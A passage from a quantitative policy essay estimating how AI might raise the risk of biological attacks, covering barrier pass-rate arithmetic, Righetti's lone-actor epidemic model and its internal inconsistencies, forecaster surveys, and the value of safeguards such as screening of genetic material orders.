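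The formula is always true, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. People who pass a difficult stage tend to be more capable than those who fail, so they are more likely to pass the next one. Suppose 10,000 plotters must each pass two stages. One in a hundred is capable and has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and the rest have a 5% chance.

| | Capable plotters | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
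| Start | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Pass the first stage | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Pass both stages | 81 | 25 | 106 |
| Succeed if the first stage disappears | 90 | 495 | 585 |

Removing the first stage raises the number of attacks from 106 to 585, or 5.5 times as many. Only about 5.9% of the plotters pass that stage, so one might expect 17 times as many attacks without it. Removing it lets through another 9,415 people, but nearly all of them fail at the next stage.

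How much the number of attacks rises when a barrier falls depends on that barrier's pass rate among people who could get through all the others. Here 585 people could pass the second stage, and 106 of them (18%) could also pass the first. Dividing 1 by 18% gives the correct multiplier, 5.5. Researchers rarely know this rate, because when someone gives up in a laboratory, they can't tell whether he could have kept his plans secret or carried out the attack.

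AI is more likely to lower a barrier than to remove it. If AI doubled the less capable plotters' chance of passing the first stage, from 5% to 10%, the number of attacks would rise by only 23%, because most successful attackers were already capable and did not need the help.

### Making several stages easier

Removing several stages can have a large effect even if removing any one of them has a small effect. In the example, removing either stage multiplies attacks by 5.5, and removing both multiplies them by 95. That is more than the product of the two separate effects, about 30, because the less capable majority no longer meets any obstacle.

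Sandberg and Nelson (2020) studied mathematically how lowering barriers affects biological attacks. According to the summary of their result in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), if the power of possible attackers follows a power law, with many weak actors and few strong ones, making several steps easier raises the chance of success by effectively shortening the chain of steps an attacker must complete. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps easier, though they call this judgement subjective.

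Lowering barriers can increase the number of attacks mainly by helping weak actors. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing each of seven steps, while ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. The weak actors would produce about two successes and the strong ones about five. If AI raised the chances at four of the steps to 60% for weak actors and 95% for strong ones, the weak actors would produce about 35 successes and the strong ones about six. Total successes would rise almost sixfold, and most would come from people who each had almost no chance of succeeding before.

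Peppin and colleagues argue that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and that a tool would matter only if it changed the whole chain by itself. The calculation does not support the second claim, because no single step accounts for the rise. But how much the rise matters depends on the steps that AI doesn't change. If one of those were almost impossible for weak actors, their successes would still multiply by 16, but from a number so close to zero that the increase would hardly matter.

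The formula also assumes that a plotter has to pass every stage. If a plotter can take either of two routes, with chances of success *a* and *b*, the chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Making one route easier then adds little if the other was already easy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both formulas in a model of cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that its model neglects correlation between stages and gives every type of attacker the same chances. This simplification turns 5.5 into 17 in the first example.

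### Finishing sooner

AI could also shorten a task without making anyone better at it. Righetti estimates that, of people who work towards an attack for a month, 32% are still working on it after three months and 8% after twelve. Cutting a twelve-month task to three months would therefore mean that four times as many people persist long enough to finish it.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly people give up. Righetti's range for the dropout rate implies that two to almost nine times as many people would finish, and Kaplan's figures for known jihadist plots imply 3.5 times as many. If the same proportion dropped out every month, about 170 times as many would finish, because almost nobody would have lasted a year.

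A shorter plot also gives other people less time to discover it. If plots had a 3% chance of discovery each month (an illustrative figure), 69% of year-long plots would stay secret, compared with 91% of three-month plots. Together with the fourfold gain in persistence, this would multiply the number of successes by more than five.

Nobody has shown that AI can speed up a weapons project this much. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI finished one task about six days sooner. Some work also has to wait for deliveries or for experiments to finish, and advice can't shorten those waits. Righetti argues that AI would change the overall success rate much only if it helped people who now stop after three to six months, because most novices who try would be in that group.

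### Skill and motive

People who could make a biological weapon have usually spent years in training. Most have careers and colleagues, and very few want to kill strangers. Most people who do want to are untrained. If this is right, attacks are rare partly because few people have both the skill and the motive, and an AI that supplied the skill to people with the motive would remove this barrier.

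Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, lists the spread of the ability to develop chemical and biological weapons among AI's possible catastrophic risks. He wrote that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose such risks. That judgement is now out of date, since Anthropic treats its recent models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training develop these weapons.

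Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that unskilled and often disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI that made mass killing easier. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees a serious risk of a major attack, possibly with millions of casualties.

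How much AI would change the number of attacks depends on how strongly skill and motive are separated. Suppose that in a population of 100 million, one million people have the necessary skill, ten in every million of the others want to carry out such an attack, and lack of skill is the only barrier.

| Wish to attack among skilled people | Attackers today | Attackers if everyone had the skill | Increase |
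|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as common as among others | 1 | 991 | 991 times |
| Equally common | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Ten times as common | 100 | 1,090 | 11 times |

The number of attackers after the barrier falls is nearly the same in every row, but the number today varies. When skill and motive rarely occur in the same person, there are fewer attackers today, so the number rises more if the barrier falls.

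It is unclear whether skilled people are less willing to attack. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a government scientist. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Amodei himself notes evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, though an engineering degree is very different from experience with viruses. There are too few cases to measure the difference in willingness.

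A second objection is that many untrained people are also impulsive, isolated or short of money, and AI would not remove those obstacles just by answering technical questions. These people would resemble the less capable plotters in the first example, who got past one barrier and failed at the next.

However, lack of skill may also keep some people from forming an intent, because someone who thinks they can't obtain a weapon has little reason to plan an attack with it. If AI made success look likely, *m* would rise along with the pass rates, and an estimate based on the number of people who try today would understate the effect.

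### Righetti's six-part model

Righetti's 2025 study gives numerical estimates for most of these questions for one kind of attack, a lone actor deliberately starting an epidemic. He counts groups of up to five people as lone actors, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of succeeding outside it, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

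In his scenario, AI passes two tests he defines in advance. It raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months by ten percentage points, and it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Nobody has shown that a model passes either test. Active Site's trial found no clear effect, but it covered only parts of the laboratory work.

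The table gives the point values in his summary. Where he expects AI to change a value, the second figure is the value with AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
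| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Among the biologists, about 20,000 people could succeed (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attacks per million people per year, they would carry out one attack about every 166 years. Adding the expected attacks from the other two groups and multiplying by 20% gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.17%. Biologists account for 70% of that chance, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model.

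If AI raises only skill, the annual chance becomes 0.8%. The number of capable people rises about ninefold, but the risk rises less than fivefold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that attempts by people without a biology doctorate would double, since more people might try if they knew AI made success more likely. That assumption raises the annual chance to 1.4%. It is plausible, but no data support it, and it accounts for almost half of the total increase.

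Righetti's headline figures are 0.15% today and about 1.0% with AI. They differ from the figures above because they are the medians of 100,000 simulations, each of which drew its values at random from his ranges. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to about 13% with AI. In such lopsided ranges, the average is well above the median. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, the average is roughly 0.35% today and 2.6% with AI. Someone who accepts the model should use the average as the chance for a single year.

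The study is inconsistent about how many people succeed outside the laboratory. The summary table labels the 67% and 33% as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text treats them as the share who succeed. The detailed tables give 26% where the summary gives 33%, and a passage in the text gives 50%. The next table shows the annual chance of an epidemic under each reading.

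| Success outside the laboratory (biologists; everyone else) | Today | AI raises skill | AI raises skill and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%; 33% (summary table, read as success) | 0.17% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 67%; 26% (detailed tables, read as success) | 0.16% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 67%; 50% (figure in the text) | 0.20% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 33%; 67% (summary table, label taken literally) | 0.17% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

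The figures fit the study's argument and headline results if they measure success, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. The mistake would be easy to miss because it doesn't change the estimate of today's risk, but it matters a great deal for the estimate with AI, where most of the risk comes from people who are not biologists.

Righetti does allow for the link between stages. His evidence suggested that about 20% of novices would succeed outside the laboratory. He used a higher figure after reviewers of a draft pointed out that anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually able or determined. He keeps that figure in the AI scenario because he assumes that better planning advice cancels out the newcomers' lower ability.

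He makes no such adjustment to the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. Reviewers thought this chance should vary with the attacker's training. If it were 10% instead of 20% for everyone except the biologists, the annual chance with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%, and the increase would be 5.5-fold instead of eightfold.

The result also depends on how skill and motive are related. If biologists were no more likely to try than science graduates, the risk today would be 0.065%, and better skills alone would multiply it by nine instead of by less than five. The risk with AI would then be about 0.6%, which is still lower than in Righetti's version.

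In Righetti's simulations, several changes together raise expected deaths more than any one of them alone. His estimate for today is 2,000 expected deaths a year. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, the figure stays below 10,000. If only the share of graduates who try rises, to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. He estimates 14,000 for the main AI scenario. In another scenario, AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus, which raises the annual chance of an epidemic only to 1.3% but expected deaths to 52,000.

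### What reviewers and forecasters expect

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. The specialists included Gary Ackerman and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied why such weapons are difficult for terrorists. The reviewers' median estimates were slightly lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI. The specialists' estimates alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, only a threefold increase. The specialists thought AI would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas Righetti's figure was 981,000.

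This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some of their ranges did not overlap.

The larger survey that Righetti used for his persistence estimates avoids this problem, because its participants had not seen his numbers. Bridget Williams and colleagues, who reported the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked about any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That threshold is higher than Righetti's, but the question covers a wider range of causes. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

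Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the specialists' reasoning, their estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters reacted less strongly. After o3 reached that level, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people predicting the results of Active Site's trial for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison is imperfect. But people may well overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds. The test also covers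 just one part of the work, so passing it may have seemed less alarming once it had happened.

When these forecasters learned how few novices had succeeded in Active Site's trial, their median estimate fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. With this fivefold difference in success, the median estimate of risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. At a success rate of 50%, it rose to 1.3%. Like Righetti, the forecasters expect risk to rise more slowly than skill, though their figures also include accidents, which better-trained novices might cause less often.

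The forecasters did not expect a gain of that size soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, so it is hard to say whether these forecasts are more likely to be too high or too low.

In the 2025 survey, the median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders.

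The example of the 10,000 plotters helps explain why new barriers might work so well in that situation. Adding a third stage as hard as the other two would reduce successes by 30%, from 106 to 74, because most of the people who already succeed are capable enough to pass it. If AI had removed one of the original stages, the same new barrier would reduce successes by 82%, from 585 to 106. A safeguard that seems hardly worth having today could therefore become valuable once AI has let many less capable people through.

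### How far to trust the numbers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that probabilities mean much when analysts cannot list what might go wrong, and they warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. They still favor numerical estimates, and propose that one group write detailed scenarios of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

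The first criticism applies less to Righetti's model than to careless uses of it. He describes one kind of attack in detail and says that the total biological risk from AI may be higher. His definition excludes weapons that do not spread from person to person and groups of more than five people, such as Aum Shinrikyo. An annual chance of 1% is therefore an estimate for that kind of attack, not for AI-assisted terrorism as a whole.

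The warning about past experience is more serious, because estimates of the share of people who would try rely mainly on history. Righetti worked partly from about two cases in 30 years in which someone with scientific training might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available. He also compared the rate of known attempts to assassinate American presidents. He dismissed some of the survey answers for science graduates as unreasonably high. Those answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and laboratory trials can't narrow that range.

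Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence on biology was too thin to set a numerical safety threshold. Kempkey and colleagues state only whether they expect a risk to rise or fall, and caution readers not to infer a large effect. Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but a government cannot weigh the cost of a safeguard against a risk without knowing roughly how large the risk is.

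Earlier forecasts give little reason for confidence. In a 2005 survey that Righetti mentions, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Binder's database lists about eight such attacks a year, most of them small, so an attack was almost certain by the database's loose definition. If the experts meant an attack that killed thousands, none occurred. Righetti also notes that two specialists in nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

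The relative increase in Righetti's model is somewhat more reliable than the annual chances. If his 20% chance of an epidemic were ten times too high for every group, both the current risk and the risk with AI would be ten times too high, but the relative increase would be the same. Errors that affect one group more than another do not cancel out, so the assumptions about biologists' motives and novices' later failures matter a lot.

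Waiting to see what happens would not settle the question either. Twenty years without an epidemic would be 97% likely if the annual chance of one were 0.15%, and still 82% likely if it were 1%.
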